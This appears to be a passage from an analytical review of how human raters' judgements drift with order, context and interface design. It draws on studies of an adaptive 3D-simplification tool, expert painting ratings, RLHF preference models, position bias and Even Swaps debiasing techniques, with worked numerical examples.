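For routine work, they recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 10,000 judgements cost $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same answer 85% of the time on average could easily score anywhere from about 70% to 100%.

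Most public datasets do not support even these simple checks. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, widely used collections of human feedback lack repeated items, alternative wordings or information about timing. PRISM links scores to pseudonymous individuals and conversations, but contains repeats only by accident. PluriHarms has detailed information about its raters but no repeated prompts. Of the three, the kidney data are the most useful for studying change because they include planned repeats across dated sessions.

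To study path effects, researchers also need to know everything a rater saw before each judgement, in what order and in what layout.

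## A design tool that learned from repeated choices and often failed to converge

In the kidney study, a participant's answers did not affect which patients came next, whereas an adaptive system uses each answer to choose what to show next. Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) studied one such system, a tool for simplifying 3D models, in *The Human in the Infinite Loop*. Most sessions that went beyond the first batch of results ended without a result that satisfied the user, but it is unclear how much of the failure came from the users' judgement.

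### What users did in each round

A 3D model is a mesh of polygons, mostly triangles, and a computer can draw it faster if it has fewer of them. Removing polygons without spoiling the model's appearance can take a specialist days or weeks. The researchers wrote software with nine adjustable parameters for this job, and wanted artists to find good settings by judging results instead of tuning the parameters by hand. Each round had four steps:

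1. The server produced four simplified versions of the model, each with different settings.
2. The user inspected them and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gave it 0 to skip a version with faulty geometry.
3. The software turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons. Ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 1, for example, produce six comparisons, in which the third version beats all the others and the fourth loses to all of them.
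4. An algorithm used the comparisons to choose settings for the next four versions.

The algorithm, preferential Bayesian optimisation, estimates how much the user would like each possible setting and how uncertain that estimate is. It tries some settings because their estimates are high and others because their estimates are uncertain. The user compares settings only within a round, so becoming stricter from one round to the next should do no harm, as long as the order within each round is right.

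### How often sessions failed

Two professional artists used the tool almost daily for three months and produced 549 sessions. In 415 of these, they stopped after the first four versions, without asking for any optimisation. Only 16 of the other 134 sessions (12%) ended with a satisfactory model.

The laboratory study had 20 participants, 16 of them with no experience of 3D modelling. Each completed ten sessions, using five models with and without wireframes (the lines of the mesh). The software stopped sessions at the eleventh round. Participants were satisfied in 97 of the 200 sessions (48.5%).

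The 12% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say why the artists stopped early in the 415 sessions. The tool did much better overall if they usually liked one of the first four versions, and worse if they usually gave up. In the first case, the remaining 134 sessions were probably the difficult ones. The laboratory participants also had simpler models and seem to have been easier to please. The versions they rated "good" had lost 61% of their polygons on average, compared with 82% for the professionals.

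Ou and colleagues also tested whether the 79 laboratory sessions that lasted at least four rounds were converging. In a successful session, ratings should rise and become less spread out. In 36 of the sessions, a statistical test indicated that the ratings were fluctuating around a constant level. Of the other 43, only four had a significant rise in the average rating, and only one had a significant fall in its spread. The proportion of polygons that the algorithm estimated were best to remove rose significantly in three sessions and fell in six.

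These trend tests are weaker evidence than the completion rates. Four ratings can occur in 24 different orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout, so an unbroken trend would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A four-round session therefore could not reach the usual 5% significance level. The analysis also excluded sessions that succeeded within three rounds. The algorithm is designed to try uncertain settings, which can pull down a round's average even while the round's best version improves. Like the virtual dog's trainers, users may also have raised their standards as the models got better, which would keep the ratings flat.

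### What the artists' explanations support

The researchers discussed some odd ratings with the two artists. In one round, an artist had given two identical versions of a head scores of 4 and 1. He confirmed that his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before, and admitted that he tended to call one version in each round terrible. If the two heads came from different settings, the algorithm would have learned that one setting was better, even though the results were the same. He had also sometimes changed his objective partway through a session.

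The other artist, judging from the front, had given 5 to all four versions of a wheel, although one had broken geometry on the back. He also said it was frustrating to see more flawed versions after a partly good one.

Ou and colleagues explain these cases with research on human judgement. They cite anchoring, in which earlier information pulls later judgements towards it, and the mental shortcuts of judging by whatever comes easily to mind or by resemblance to a familiar case. They suggest that loss aversion made users stick to results they knew and reject better but unfamiliar ones, and that users were less likely to notice further improvements after seeing several good models.

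| Observation | Explanation from judgement research | Simpler possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Identical heads scored 4 and 1 | Anchoring on earlier versions | A habit of giving one version a very low score |
| A broken wheel scored 5 | A shortcut based on similar cases | He didn't look at the back |
| Ratings stopped improving | Loss aversion and reduced sensitivity | Too few rounds to search nine parameters |

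The interviews are decent evidence that earlier versions affected one artist's ratings, but poor evidence of loss aversion, which the researchers did not measure. An artist who is annoyed by a worse model may just be noticing that it is worse, and changing one's objective is not a bias. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents loss aversion as one of the ways the tool's output influenced users. The discussion section is more careful and states that the analysis examines only correlation.

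The biggest gap is that the study has no comparison with a perfectly consistent user. A typical laboratory session of five rounds covered about 20 versions. Nine parameters with only two values each would already give 512 combinations, so a consistent user might often have failed too. Polygon reduction also produces unusable results for some models whatever the settings. Ou and colleagues mention simulated users as a possible next step. Running the same algorithm with simulated users who never contradict themselves would show how many of the failures could be due to human inconsistency.

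They also propose changes to the tool, such as a timeline of saved results and highlights showing what has changed since the last round. They did not test whether these would help.

### How one mistake can rule out the best setting

Biased answers accumulate in Even Swaps, but the user has every option in the table from the start. In an adaptive search, a mistaken answer may prevent the best option from ever appearing.

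Suppose a user is adjusting one setting between 0 and 100. The ideal is 70, and the user prefers whichever value is closer to it. A halving search first offers 25 and 75. If the user chooses 75, the ideal must be above 50, so the search discards everything below that and divides the upper half in the same way.

Now suppose the user mistakenly chooses 25. The search discards everything above 50, including 70, and offers 12.5 and 37.5. The user correctly chooses 37.5, then 43.75 over 31.25, and so on. Every later answer is right, but the search ends up at 50, 20 points from the ideal. The user keeps choosing the higher option, a sign that the ideal lies outside the remaining range, but a plain halving search cannot return to values it has discarded.

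The same mistake would have caused a much smaller error later on. After three correct answers, the range would be 62.5 to 75, and a mistake on the fourth question would lead the search to 68.75, only 1.25 points from the ideal. Random error is less likely on the first question because its options are far apart, but a misread label or a misleading first impression could still cause a mistake.

A probabilistic search keeps the whole range and gives each part a weight, its estimated probability of containing the ideal. Each answer shifts the weights. Suppose the search uses an 80% probability that each answer is right, and each question is about the point that divides the total weight in half. The table compares the two searches when the first answer is wrong and the next three are right.

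| Answer | Range left in the halving search | Weight above 50 in the probabilistic search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 to 50 | 20% |
| Right | 25 to 50 | 32% |
| Right | 37.5 to 50 | 51% |
| Right | 43.75 to 50 | 80% |

The probabilistic search can recover, but it takes three correct answers to give the upper half the weight that a single correct answer would have given it at the start. The search also relies on errors being independent. Asking a question again corrects a slip, but if a user has got used to low settings and wrongly prefers 25 to 75 each time, the second answer raises the weight on settings below 50 from 80% to 94%.

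The 3D tool used a probabilistic method, so an early mistake could not permanently exclude a setting, as it could in the halving search. But a mistake could still make the algorithm less likely to try good settings in the few rounds before the user stopped. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, note that these methods can handle noisy answers but need many more rounds to do so, which is a burden when a person has to answer.

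That paper, written in 2022 but not published until 2026, also shows that such loops don't always stall. It analysed 360 people who shortened news summaries or adjusted the colours of photographs over at most 20 rounds. In both tasks, users' ratings rose significantly over the sessions. Summaries got shorter with no detectable loss of overlap with a human-written one, which was the participants' goal. The colour results are less informative because a brighter photograph isn't necessarily a better one. The researchers also excluded the other 275 of 635 participants after checks that included minimum answering times, so careless feedback was rarer than it might be in ordinary use.

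### What newer methods assume about users

Recent research on interactive preference learning has mostly made algorithms better at handling random error. One approach is the dueling bandit, which repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set, asks which is better, and tries to find the overall winner in as few comparisons as possible. Wang, Sun and Li, in *Preference is More than Comparisons*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, describe the standard version. For each pair, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the probability that one option beats the other:

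upper limit = wins / n + √(c × ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the user has compared this pair, t is the total number of comparisons so far, and c is a constant above 0.5. An option remains a possible winner while its upper limit against every rival is above 50%.

Suppose 75 has lost its only comparison with 25, after ten comparisons in total. With c at 0.6, its upper limit is about 118%, so the algorithm can still ask about it. If 75 had won only 15 of 60 comparisons with 25, after 300 comparisons in total, the limit would be about 49%, and the algorithm would treat 25 as better. The high limit after few comparisons makes it hard for one mistake to eliminate an option, but few people would answer 300 questions about a 3D model.

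The method allows a user to give different answers to the same question, and even to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, provided that some other option beats all three. But it assumes that the probability of each answer is fixed, which is not true if there is a path effect.

Wang and colleagues reduce the number of questions by counting an answer about one pair, with less weight, towards similar pairs. They tested this in up to 2,000 simulated rounds, with data that included rankings of sushi and cars collected earlier from real people. These stored rankings stay the same whatever the algorithm asks first, so the tests could not reveal a path effect.

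Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal option with about as many comparisons as it would need numerical scores. Their proof assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't cover users whose preferences depend on earlier questions.

In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) present a method that compares each new product with the previous one and lets users report no difference when the gap is too small to notice. They state that the method does not model presentation-order or carry-over effects, although the previous product is an obvious reference point in every comparison. In their main simulations, artificial users answered according to the same model of noise and indifference that the method assumes.

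They also tried the method with three operators of a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes. Each operator completed 30 rounds and was satisfied with the final settings. Each then made one to four attempts to find better settings by hand, but did not prefer any of the results. This outcome is better than the 3D tool's, but with only three people and no competing method, it shows little more than that the approach is practical. The settings for the first 15 rounds followed a fixed plan, so the operators' answers could not affect which products came next until halfway through.

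Other recent studies tested adaptive questions on more people, but in short sessions. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants answered six questions per task, each a choice between two robot movements, and tried the competing methods in randomised order. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used ten questions per task and balanced the order of the tasks. It also told participants which feature to focus on, such as the robot's distance from a laptop, which could make their answers more consistent than those of ordinary users. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers judge images over repeated rounds and asked them how much mental effort each type of feedback took.

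Randomising or balancing the order helps stop an order effect from favouring one method or task, but it does not measure how earlier questions changed later answers. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users of the 3D tool to different first batches. They would also need to run simulated users with fixed preferences from the same first batches, because an adaptive algorithm may reach different results from different starting points even when every answer is consistent.

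## Ratings, comparisons and question wording in feedback interfaces

Because the 3D tool compared versions only within a round, its users could become stricter between rounds without misleading the algorithm. A short derivation shows why. Suppose a rater scores each answer by its distance from a reference point, R:

score = quality − R

A rater who has been reading answers that average 4 gives an answer worth 6 a score of +2, while a rater who has been reading answers that average 7 gives it −1. The scores differ by 3 points because the raters had read different answers beforehand.

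Now suppose both raters compare this answer with another one worth 5. The reference point cancels out:

(6 − R) − (5 − R) = 1

One rater scores two answers +2 and +1, and another scores the same answers −1 and −2. Both score the first answer 1 point higher, so under the Bradley-Terry formula both choose it about 73% of the time.

### The limits of cancellation

The derivation weights losses and gains equally. With Tversky and Kahneman's multiplier of 2.25 for losses, and ignoring the curvature of their value function, the second rater's −1 and −2 become −2.25 and −4.5. The gap between the two answers grows from 1 point to 2.25, and the rater picks the better answer about 90% of the time. The rater still favours the better answer, but a reward model trained on these choices would overestimate how much better it is.

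Cancellation can fail completely when each answer is better on a different attribute. A new reference point can then reverse the choice between them, as it did with the accurate draft and the concise one.

The subtraction also removes information that developers may need. The difference between answers worth 6 and 5 is the same as the difference between answers worth 2 and 1. Raters who only compare leaflets cannot report that both leave out the alcohol warning. Scores can reflect this, but *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on generated text, notes that people may find it hard to reduce a complex output to one number, and that scores may not separate outputs of similar quality.

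### Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected ratings and comparisons from the same people on the same items. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in three categories, with five specialists and 50 paintings per category. They judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, first rating every painting from 1 to 5 on each. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of paintings per category, about half of all possible pairs.

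The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. In the rankings of 50 paintings, an expert's placement of a painting differed from the group's by an average of 5.38 places with comparisons and 6.64 with ratings.

Some of this advantage probably came from the extra work experts put into the comparisons, which took 108 hours, while the ratings took 7. For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, which averages out more random error. But Zhao and colleagues also used each expert's ratings to work out which painting the expert favoured in each of the 612 pairs. Experts agreed less on these implied choices than on the direct ones (0.306 against 0.373 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of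 agreement that corrects for chance), so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference. Ties may explain part of it, since a five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings to share a score.

The experts also used the scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 and shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. These differences can't explain much of the gap in agreement, because an expert who is equally strict with every painting ranks them in much the same order as a lenient one. If an expert's reference point moved during the session, that could lower agreement, because the expert would score some paintings more harshly than others.

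The study cannot show whether that happened. The researchers did not vary what the experts saw before a given painting. All the experts rated first and compared second, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them, as the researchers acknowledge. During the ratings, the experts could also consult reference paintings for each score level in a side panel. This was sensible, but it may have kept the experts' reference point fixed and hidden the problem that comparisons should solve. Higher agreement would not rule out an effect of earlier paintings either, because experts who saw the paintings in the same order could all drift in the same direction.

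A direct test could adapt the cover-letter design from the discussion of early errors. One group would first see a run of poor paintings, and another a run of good ones. Half of each group would then rate a common set of paintings, while the other half compared them. If the derivation is right, the first run should change the ratings but have little effect on which paintings win the comparisons.

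Evidence from chatbot answers also suggests that comparisons can pick up finer differences. In the dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two answers from 1 to 5 and then said which was better and by how much. When the answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Overall, though, the preferences correlated strongly with the differences in score (0.90).

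That correlation may overstate how well the formats agree. The annotators scored both answers in the same task, so they could already compare them, and someone who has just given scores of 4 and 3 may be reluctant to prefer the 3. The choice of format made little difference to the reward models' performance. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, a model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0 and the best one trained only on comparisons got 92.7. Training on the scores first and then the comparisons gave 93.7.

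### Teaching raters to use the standard an algorithm assumes

When an interface asks for comparisons, raters may still decide for themselves what to compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the interface can influence that decision. Participants judged short paths through a grid on which a delivery vehicle loses points for each move, collects coins, gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. The researchers taught all participants these rewards before asking for feedback.

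An algorithm that learns from such comparisons has to assume what makes people prefer one path to another. One common assumption is the partial return, which is simply the score so far. Another is regret, the amount a path loses compared with the best possible play:

regret = V*(start) − (score so far + V*(end))

V* is the highest further score available from a given tile. Suppose V* is 43 at the start. Path A picks up two coins, scores −1 and ends where V* is 42. Path B picks up no coins, scores −3 and ends closer to the destination, where V* is 46. A path's regret is V* at the start minus the sum of the path's score and V* at its end, so regret is 2 for A and 0 for B. A rater who judges by the score so far prefers A, and one who judges by regret prefers B.

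Regret is like the advantage function with the sign reversed, except that it measures against the best possible behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour. When two paths start on the same tile, V*(start) cancels out of the comparison, as R did.

In the first study, one group of Mechanical Turk workers saw each path's score so far, another saw its regret, and a control group saw only the paths. Each participant judged 35 to 50 pairs, and nobody told them to use the numbers. Seeing either number moved answers strongly towards the rule based on that number. Developers couldn't use this method on a real system, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function they are trying to learn from the feedback. The groups also judged different pairs, which may have contributed to the differences in their answers.

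In the second study, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 18 pairs and got corrections on 12 of them. They then each judged 50 new pairs. Their answers also moved towards the rule. But this study changed the question as well as the training. Trained raters had to say which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, while the control group said which path they preferred.

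The third study changed only the question. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers modestly towards the score so far, while asking about decision-making had no detectable effect.

The table shows how often answers matched each rule. It includes a follow-up to the second study in which participants learned a rule on the delivery task and then judged paths in an unfamiliar space game.

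| Study | Rule | Raters (influenced, control) | Match in control group | Match in influenced group | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Score so far | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Score so far | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
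| Training, new game | Score so far | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Score so far | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The last column shows whether reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control answers. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test.

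The training and wording results are less certain than their significance levels suggest. The tests compare hundreds of answers, but these came from only nine or ten people per group, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The researchers also removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 1 of 11 from the regret group in the training study, and 33 of 60 people in the wording study, because they failed checks of attention or understanding. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and the two groups in the training study may have differed in more than their training.

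Rewording can also have unintended effects. In another follow-up, with ten people per group, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would make raters consider the reward they could expect after each path, including the effects of luck. The question didn't significantly move answers towards that standard, but it did move them towards one based on regret. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the earlier study by voting among themselves, and it would be safer to try several on raters first.

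### Answers that fit the model without being truer

One objection to these interfaces is that they only produce the answers an algorithm expects. If developers tell people to prefer the path with more coins, the answers will show a preference for coins. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether answers are real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Developers could more easily ignore that question when the answers fit the algorithm's assumptions well.

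Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they are trying to change only how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. They also address the objection that the interventions may just have taught people more about the rewards. They argue that this would have made the influenced answers fit both rules better, but in the three main studies each set of answers fitted its target rule best. They had also excluded people who did not understand the rewards.

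This answers the narrower objection well but doesn't settle the main one, because we would also expect the target rule to fit best if raters had simply followed their instructions.

The learned reward functions are better evidence, because the researchers knew the true rewards and could check whether an agent trained on the feedback behaved well. In most cases it did so more often, which suggests that the answers had become more useful as well as a better fit. But fit and usefulness did not always improve together. Training raters to use the score so far, for example, increased the fit from 53.7% to 75.5% but made the learned reward functions worse. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule. Their conclusion says that all the training improved the reward functions, which contradicts their summary of results. In the space game, training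 in regret improved the reward functions without improving the fit. A developer who checked only the fit would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the reward functions in both cases.

The raters' own opinions also support this. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to judge by regret gave their rule 6.3 on average, while those trained to judge by the score so far gave theirs 4.2. The second group mostly applied their rule even though they only partly accepted it.

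The objection is therefore stronger for some interfaces than for others. Telling raters to judge whether a leaflet is safe for patients makes the question clearer, and a rater who had been judging its style can reasonably change their answer. An instruction to count warnings and ignore everything else would produce very consistent data about something few raters care about. Asking raters how often they agree with the rule, as this study did, is an easy way to tell these two kinds of instruction apart.

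Developers have no true reward function to check against for a condolence letter, so they would have to rely mainly on such opinions. The choice between the two rules also matters less for ordinary chatbot feedback, which usually concerns a single reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for tasks with many steps. They did not test whether a stated standard protects raters from the influence of earlier outputs. It might, because regret gives raters a baseline that does not depend on what they have recently seen.

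### Left or right, first or second

The cancellation of R assumes that raters judge both answers against the same reference point. But people read one answer before the other, and the first may become the standard for the second. In the extreme case where it replaces R entirely, the first answer's apparent lead is:

(first − R) − (second − first) = (first − second) + (first − R)

The extra term, first − R, is a position effect that depends on the rater's history. Raters used to poor answers would favour the answer they read first, and raters used to good answers would favour the second. For example, after answers averaging 4, an answer worth 6 leads one worth 5 by 3 points if it is read first, but ties with it if it is read second. After answers averaging 7, it ties if it is read first and leads by 3 points if it is read second.

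If half the raters see each order, the better answer's average lead is 1.5 points in both cases, so R cancels out again. Randomising the order therefore removes more than a simple preference for the left or right, but it doesn't make any single answer reliable, and the average lead is still larger than the true lead of 1 point.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second answer may have made a stronger impression because people read it later, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The second answer also scored higher on helpfulness in 39.3% of tasks and lower in 33.9%. This fits with the second answers being better, but position could have influenced the scores too. Showing some pairs in both orders would separate the explanations.

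A change to the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites provides stronger evidence that position matters. In August 2009, the sites stopped listing equally scored answers from oldest to newest and began to put them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. This effect grew with the number of answers on the page, perhaps because fewer people read to the end. An interface with two answers may therefore have much less position bias than one with eight. An earlier analysis of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, found no significant effect.

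Using AI systems as judges does not avoid position effects. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave twelve AI judges pairs of responses in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Their verdict was the same in both orders in only 64.8% of comparisons. These results are not evidence about human raters.

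### Earlier scores and slider defaults

An interface that displays earlier scores gives raters another reference point. This helps them use the scale consistently, but if an earlier score was too generous, the mistake carries over. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues put the ratings first so that the results of comparisons could not influence the scores, and included the two-day rest partly so that experts would forget their exact scores.

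A slider's starting position, such as the midpoint in the virtual dog experiment, can have a similar effect. Suppose raters move a slider only 80% of the way from its starting point to the score they have in mind. If it always starts at 50, an answer they think is worth 90 gets 82 and one worth 10 gets 18. Scores bunch towards the middle, but their order stays the same because everyone's scores move towards 50 by the same proportion.

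Starting the slider at the rater's previous score would be worse. An answer worth 70 would get 64 after a score of 40, but 74 after a score of 90. The default would create a path effect of 10 points even if the rater had the same opinion of the answer in both cases. If the next answer was also worth 70, the gap would shrink to 2 points, so the error fades when the rater keeps adjusting.

The 80% is an assumption, and the effect in a real interface could be much smaller. Developers can measure it by randomly varying where the slider starts. They can also hide the slider's marker until the rater clicks, which removes the starting value and distinguishes a skipped question from a rating of 50.

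### Feedback during a conversation or at the end

Chatbot users can rate each reply as it arrives or the whole conversation afterwards. A rating at the end relies on memory, and under the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its ending, and much less by its average.

Suppose a user would rate five replies 6, 6, 1, 6 and 8 out of 10, an average of 5.4. A simple version of the peak-end rule averages the ratings of the most extreme reply and the last one, so it predicts that the user will remember the conversation as a 4.5. If the same replies came in the order 6, 6, 8, 6 and 1, the average would still be 5.4, but the reply rated 1 would be both the most extreme and the last, so the remembered score would drop to 1, which is a large order effect.

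The rule isn't necessarily a bias. Someone revising a cover letter keeps only the last draft, so giving the ending most of the weight is reasonable. In an emotional support conversation, a cruel reply in the middle may matter a great deal even if the conversation ends well, and averaging the five ratings would understate its importance.

Research on emotions during video games has faced the same choice. Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *PREFAB* that reporting feelings during an activity tends to be more accurate but interrupts it, while reporting them afterwards leads to more memory errors as the delay grows. As a compromise, they let people play without interruption and then review recordings of only the moments when a model predicts that their feelings changed sharply. In a study with 25 participants, this took less mental effort than labelling the whole recording and made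 people more confident in their reports, without lowering the quality of the reports.

Moon and colleagues based their method on the peak-end rule without testing the rule itself. Their participants also reported their own emotions, not the quality of an AI system's output. Chat logs would still allow a similar approach, since users could reread a few important replies before scoring the conversation. They would then rely less on memory, but whoever selected the replies would also influence the score.

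When users rate every reply, developers can see which one caused a problem. But this interrupts users, and their earlier scores can influence later ones. In systems like PRISM, early ratings also affect which replies come next.

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could show people finished conversations, so that ratings could not affect the replies. Each conversation would contain several independent questions, so it would still make sense if the researchers changed their order. Half the participants would rate each reply, and half would rate only the whole conversation. In both groups, some people would see the worst reply in the middle and others would see it at the end. If the peak-end rule applies, moving the worst reply to the end should lower the overall ratings more than it lowers the average of the individual ratings.

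## Cancelling biases by changing the questions

Showing half the raters the answers in one order and half in the other cancels a position effect without making any individual rater less biased. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, extend this idea to a series of trade-off questions. They propose four techniques for arranging the questions so that biased answers offset each other. These techniques don't require the person answering to think differently or the analyst to adjust the answers afterwards. *BA-DPO* (2026) instead presents a way to estimate and remove annotators' shared bias after they have answered.

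No published experiment appears to have tested any of the four techniques on people giving feedback to an AI system. The evidence for them comes from simulations of Even Swaps.

### A virtual reference option

When the reference is one of the real options, a loss-averse user makes every swap in the other options, and the errors all favour those options. A virtual reference is an invented option that nobody can choose. In an example from Lahtinen and colleagues, three flats cost €700, €900 and €800 a month and measure 30, 40 and 35 m² respectively. The virtual flat costs €800 a month and measures 35 m², and the user changes all three real flats to match it.

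This would have helped the loss-averse tenant who was choosing between flats A and B. Suppose the virtual flat has a 40-minute commute and 42.5 m², halfway between the two. Each real flat then needs one swap that improves it and one that makes it worse:

| | Commute becomes 40 minutes | Floor area becomes 42.5 m² | Final rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A (€800) | +€13.30 | −€30 | €783.30 |
| Flat B (€825) | −€30 | +€13.30 | €808.30 |

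A wins by the true margin of €25. The technique also works well when the differences are unequal. When the commute is worth €60 and the floor area €20, it reduces B's unwarranted advantage from €20 to about €3.30.

With two flats, the number of swaps rises from two to four. With eight flats, the user makes eight swaps per attribute instead of seven, which fits Jenytin's observation that the extra work is small.

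For AI feedback, a developer could write a leaflet of middling length, accuracy and readability and ask raters to judge every draft against it. This would work only if the raters used that leaflet as their reference point. They might still compare each draft with the previous one despite the instructions.

The standard leaflet would also become less useful as the system improved. Suppose two drafts are 3 and 4 points better than it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they beat it about 95% and 98% of the time. A developer would need about 570 comparisons for each draft to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 35 if the two drafts were compared directly. The developer could switch to a better standard leaflet, but scores from before and after the switch would be measured against different leaflets.

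### An auxiliary measuring stick

Lahtinen and colleagues suggest countering measuring-stick bias by stating the compensation in an auxiliary attribute on which all the options are equal. In their example, all three flats have a 60-minute commute, and the user states every compensation in minutes of commuting. The user may still give commuting too much weight, but this no longer favours any one flat.

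The tenant who gave the measuring stick 1.3 times its proper weight was choosing between flat C, which was €50 cheaper, and flat D, whose shorter commute was worth €56. Suppose both flats are the same distance from a park, and each minute of that walk is worth €4 to the tenant. C's lower rent is then worth 12.5 minutes of walking and D's shorter commute is worth 14, but the tenant says about 9.6 and 10.8. Both answers are too low by the same proportion, so D still rates higher.

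The margin is only 1.2 minutes, though, so a small random error could reverse it. Jenytin warns that people may be less certain when they can't use the measure they want. An unfamiliar unit could therefore remove a bias but add enough noise to make the choice no more reliable.

An AI interface could ask raters how many extra seconds they would wait for a leaflet with an alcohol warning, and how many for a shorter leaflet, even though both drafts arrive equally fast. Some raters would find this question absurd. If the warning is compulsory, no time saved can make up for leaving it out. Ordinary ratings and comparisons ask about overall quality, so they may have no measuring-stick bias to remove. The technique is better suited to interfaces that ask for explicit trade-offs, such as how many extra words a rater would accept in exchange for another example.

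### Rotating the reference point

In Even Swaps, rotating the reference point means using different options as the reference for different attributes. The tenant who altered the commute in B and the floor area in A did this. In AI feedback, a simple equivalent would be to ask about the same two outputs twice, using each as the baseline once.

Suppose a revised answer gains 4 points in accuracy over the draft and loses 3 in brevity. If points on both attributes are equally valuable, the revision is better by 1 point. Suppose also that the rater gives losses 1.5 times their proper weight.

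With the draft as the baseline, the revision's value is:

4 − (1.5 × 3) = −0.5

So the rater prefers the draft by 0.5. With the revision as the baseline, going back to the draft would lose 4 points of accuracy and gain 3 of brevity. The revision's lead is then:

(1.5 × 4) − 3 = 3

The rater now prefers the revision by 3. The average of −0.5 and 3 is 1.25, which has the right sign but is 25% too large.

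The average has the right sign for any other gain a and loss b too, as long as the loss weight L is the same for both attributes:

[(a − L × b) + (L × a − b)] / 2 = (1 + L) / 2 × (a − b)

Because the factor (1 + L) / 2 is always positive, developers don't need to know how loss-averse the rater is, or even whether the rater gives losses more weight than gains.

But the method can fail if the weights differ. Suppose the rater multiplies losses of accuracy by 1.2 and losses of brevity by 2.0:

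- With the draft as the baseline, the revision's lead is 4 − (2.0 × 3) = −2.
- With the revision as the baseline, its lead is (1.2 × 4) − 3 = 1.8.
- The average is −0.1, so the rater appears to prefer the worse answer.

With these weights, the average favours the revision only if the gain in accuracy is more than 1.36 times the loss of brevity (3.0 ÷ 2.2). Here the gain is 1.33 times the loss, but a gain of 5 points would have been enough. Unequal weights are therefore most dangerous when the two outputs are close, which is also when rotation is most needed. If one output is much better, the rater will probably choose it from either baseline.

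The weights may not be equal, because the strength of loss aversion varied in the medical trade-offs that Bleichrodt and Pinto studied. Rotation can still reduce the error when the weights are unequal. In the example, the average is 1.1 points from the truth, while the answer from the draft baseline alone is 3 points away.

The calculation also assumes that raters report how much better an output is, but most interfaces record only which one they chose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater with equal loss weights would choose the revision 38% of the time from the draft baseline and 95% of the time from the revision baseline. The average, 67%, correctly favours the revision. But a rater asked once from each baseline would choose each output once, a tie, about 61% of the time. A developer would need answers from many raters to see the preference.

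Changing the rater's baseline may also be hard. Asking "You have the revision. Would you go back to the draft?" might not change it, especially if the rater has just spent ten minutes with the draft. A rater who recognises the pair may also repeat the first answer to be consistent. Giving each baseline to a different group of raters would prevent that, as long as the groups were similar.

### Starting again with fewer options

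Lahtinen and colleagues also suggest stopping partway through Even Swaps and starting again with only the remaining options, in their original form. This removes the errors that earlier swaps introduced into those options. Flat B, whose rent had fallen from €825 to €791.70 after two biased swaps, would return to €825. But a restart does not bring back an option that the user eliminated by mistake.

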